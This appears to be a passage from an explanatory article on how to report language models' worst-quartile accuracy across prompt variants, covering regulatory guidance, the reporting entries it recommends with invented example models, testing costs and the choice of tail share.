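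Their advice on using the score is more persuasive. They suggest setting a maximum acceptable tail score, excluding the models above it, and sorting the rest into tiers. Models whose bootstrap intervals overlap share a tier, because the test can't show which is better. This would also suit worst-quartile scores, since a precise ranking by a noisy score overstates certainty.

### Official guidance and model reports

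In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, institutes from nine countries and the EU advise outside evaluators to choose a statistic that suits their purpose, such as mean accuracy for typical performance or worst-case statistics for risk assessment. They also ask evaluators to report uncertainty, keep full logs and record the prompt templates, but they don't specify a worst-case statistic or a number of prompt variants. This is the network's first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), so later ones may be more specific.

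The network advises evaluators who adjust their prompts to do so on separate data. Its rule of thumb is to start by reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final test, but testing on fewer items can make a worst-quartile score less reliable. With 500 items, 100 to 150 would remain for the final test, and the selection bias for 20 equally good variants would be 4 to 5 points instead of about 2. A tester who fixes the variants in advance can use all the items for the final test.

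The US agency NIST released draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several relevant passages. The draft warns that differences in prompt format may add random or systematic variation that the statistical analysis misses. It also lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice and suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results.

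The Princeton researchers asked NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes, the distribution of failure severity, and the change in performance when prompts vary. They had tested 14 models as agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and found that the agents often coped with technical failures such as timeouts but failed when someone reworded the instructions.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI focuses more on the top of the score distribution. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires developers who have signed the code to use the best available methods, such as prompt engineering, for bringing out a model's abilities, so that tests don't underestimate them. This makes sense for dangerous abilities, where the best prompt matters more than the worst.

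Developers' own reports also tend to give scores from the high end of a model's range. Nalbandyan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most reports on new models gave one score per benchmark, from a prompt tuned to maximize that score. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation methods of eight developers. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in which the model had five attempts at each task and passed if any succeeded. This is a reasonable way to look for dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer.

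### Where the default prompt ranks

A single published score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how its prompt compares with others. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen took six embedding models' published leaderboard scores on 11 tasks and compared them with the same models' scores under roughly 40 prompts per task. Some published scores were far from typical. The BGE family's scores on tweet sentiment classification were in the lower tail, so the default prompts made these models look worse than most alternatives would have. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's score on MIRACL, a search task, was unusually high.

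Most of the models' published scores tended to be above the median. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this doesn't require bad intentions, because a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. This choice can affect a ranking even if only one developer makes it. When BGE-large used its best prompts and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third.

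The six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters and produce numbers instead of text, so the study is better evidence about how scores get published than about the size of prompt effects in chatbots. The remedy is to report the default prompt's accuracy and its rank among the variants, which takes little extra work for anyone who has already tested several.

### A minimum list

The table below lists what a report should contain, with example entries for an invented model, E. The tester also tested another invented model, F, on the same variants and items.

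| Entry | Problem if it is missing | Model E (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy and worst-quartile score | A reader can't tell a model that is weak everywhere from one with a few bad variants | 81.2% and 67.0% |
| Number of variants, items and models | Noise from a small test can look like prompt sensitivity | 20 variants, 500 items, 2 models |
| Own or shared quartile | The score may depend on the other models in the study | Own |
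| Rounding rule | With five variants, the choice of rule can change the score by 10 points | None needed, because 20/4 = 5 |
| 95% interval, choosing the quartile again in each redraw | Small differences between models look real | 63.7% to 70.0% |
| Variants in the quartile, and any that the tester left out | Readers can't judge whether the bad prompts resemble their own | V17 (typing errors), V12 (instruction moved), V18 (short words missing), V9 (options on one line), V5 (passive voice); none left out |
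| Rank of the default prompt | Readers can't tell whether a single-prompt score was lucky | V1: 88%, tied for third of 20 |
| All variant accuracies | Readers can't apply a different share, weighting or rounding rule | V1 to V20: 88, 86, 89, 85, 78, 87, 84, 86, 74, 88, 83, 61, 87, 85, 89, 82, 52, 70, 84, 86 |

If E's developer had published only the default score of 88%, readers would have expected a score almost 7 points above the mean and 21 points above the worst-quartile score. From the mean and the worst-quartile score, readers can calculate that E averages (4 × 81.2 − 67.0)/3 = 85.9% on the other 15 variants, so it usually scores a little above its mean and sometimes far below it.

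F has a mean of 77.0% and a worst-quartile score of 70.0%. It scores 67, 69, 70, 71, 73, 74, 75, 76, 77 and 78 under its ten worst variants and averages 81 under the other ten. F leads by 3 points on the worst quartile, but a reader should not conclude from the two scores alone that F is better with difficult prompts. Because the models answered the same items, the tester should calculate the difference between them in each bootstrap redraw and report an interval for it. If that interval runs from −0.5 to 6.6 points in F's favour, the test doesn't establish which model has the better worst quartile. Comparing the models' separate intervals is less precise, because they can overlap even when the difference is clear.

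Testers can also calculate uncertainty with generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can account for differences between items. NIST used data on 22 language models and three benchmarks to show that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. That work concerns ordinary accuracy, so a tester who uses the method for a worst-quartile score still has to include the choice of the quartile in the calculation.

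Leaving out a variant can reverse the comparison between E and F. Suppose the tester removes V17, the variant with typing errors, as an outlier, as Nalbandyan and colleagues did with their worst prompt. A quarter of the remaining 19 variants is 4.75, and with fractional weighting E's score rises from 67.0% to 72.5%. If F scored 75% under V17, its score falls only from 70.0% to 69.8%, which puts E ahead. The exclusion may be justified if nobody who uses the model makes that many typing errors, but readers need to know about it, and it is safest to report both results.

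The full list of accuracies takes one line per model and can go in an appendix. A leaderboard has less room, but an entry such as "81.2 / 67.0 (20 × 500, own)" gives the two scores, the size of the test and the kind of quartile. The tester should also publish the individual answers where possible, because a reader who has only the accuracies can recalculate the scores but can't bootstrap the items or check the scoring. If a benchmark's questions are private so that developers can't train on them, the tester can still release a table of right and wrong answers that identifies the questions only by number.

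### Cost

A laboratory that already reports a mean over several variants can calculate the worst-quartile score from the same answers. Moving from one prompt to several is expensive, since a test of 500 items takes 500 answers with one prompt, 4,000 with eight variants and 10,000 with 20. Outside evaluators often have small budgets, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices they should prioritize.

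Testing in two stages requires fewer answers. The tester could run all 20 variants on 50 items, which takes 1,000 answers, and then run only the eight lowest-scoring variants on the other 450 items. The total is 4,600 answers, less than half as many as the full test. The worst-quartile score should come only from the 450 new items. An accuracy of 80% on 50 items has a standard error of almost 6 points, so the first stage works well for finding variants that are far below the rest but may miss some that are slightly below.

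If even that is impractical, a tester can use fewer variants and keep all the items, or report the accuracy under one prompt and state that the test didn't measure prompt sensitivity. Either is more useful than a worst-quartile score that is mostly noise.

### A second number to optimize

Developers try to improve whatever scores people publish, and they could train a model to do well on a known set of bad prompts without making it more reliable in general. This risk applies to any benchmark score, but a single-prompt score is easier to manipulate because a developer only has to choose another prompt. A developer who wants to raise a worst-quartile score over a fixed set of variants that someone else chose has to improve the model's answers under the variants it handles worst.

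That protection disappears if developers choose the variants themselves, because they could leave out the difficult ones or add many near-copies of an easy one. Testers can reduce the problem by fixing the variants, the share and the rounding rule before they see any results. They can also publish the rules for producing variants but keep some of the variants private, and replace them from time to time.

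A developer might also sacrifice average accuracy to improve the lowest quarter. Some users would want this and others would not, and reporting both scores lets them see that it happened. The sacrifice isn't inevitable. *CVaR-RMD* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes search methods for three kinds of optimization problem and a program keeps those with the best tail average instead of the best mean. The selected methods failed less often, and their average performance remained competitive. These results concern search methods rather than answers to reworded questions. For language models, Cao and colleagues found in 2024 that existing techniques did little to improve performance on the worst prompts, so the worst-quartile score would have been hard to raise at that time.

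### Why a quarter

The choice of 25% is a convention, and a tester could average a different share. *CVaR-RMD* treats the size of the tail as an adjustable setting. One default value worked well in all its experiments, but the best value may depend on how much a user cares about the worst cases compared with the average. The best share of prompt variants to average may depend on the same preference, and the choice can change which model scores higher. The next table gives the averages for E and F over the lowest 10%, 25% and 50% of their variants, and the mean over all of them. The last two columns come from calculations for normally distributed scores.

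| Share | Variants out of 20 | Model E | Model F | Selection bias, in points | Variants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 2.9 | 160 |
| 25% | 5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 2.2 | 88 |
| 50% | 10 | 75.3 | 73.0 | 1.4 | 59 |
| 100% (the mean) | 20 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 0 | 43 |

As before, the selection bias is for 20 equally good variants at 80%, tested on 500 items, and the last column is for estimating to within 1 point with 90% confidence when the standard deviation is 4 points.

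F is far ahead on the worst tenth and slightly ahead on the worst quarter, while E leads on the worst half and on the mean. The lead switches from F to E when the share increases from six variants (30%) to seven (35%). A tester who chose the share after seeing these results could make either model the winner.

A smaller share is more sensitive to bad prompts but needs a larger test. The lower limit of 4M − 3 for the worst quarter becomes, for any share α,

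$$W_\alpha \ge 1 - \frac{1 - M}{\alpha}$$

If a model's mean score across prompt variants is 90%, its average over the worst half of the variants must be at least 80%, but its average over the worst tenth could be 0%.

For tests with roughly 8 to 40 variants, the worst quarter is a sensible compromise. It includes at least two variants, and its score can still be well below the mean. Results are also easier to compare if everyone uses the same share, even if another share would have been just as good. A tester with several hundred variants, or one assessing a serious risk, can also report the worst tenth or twentieth.
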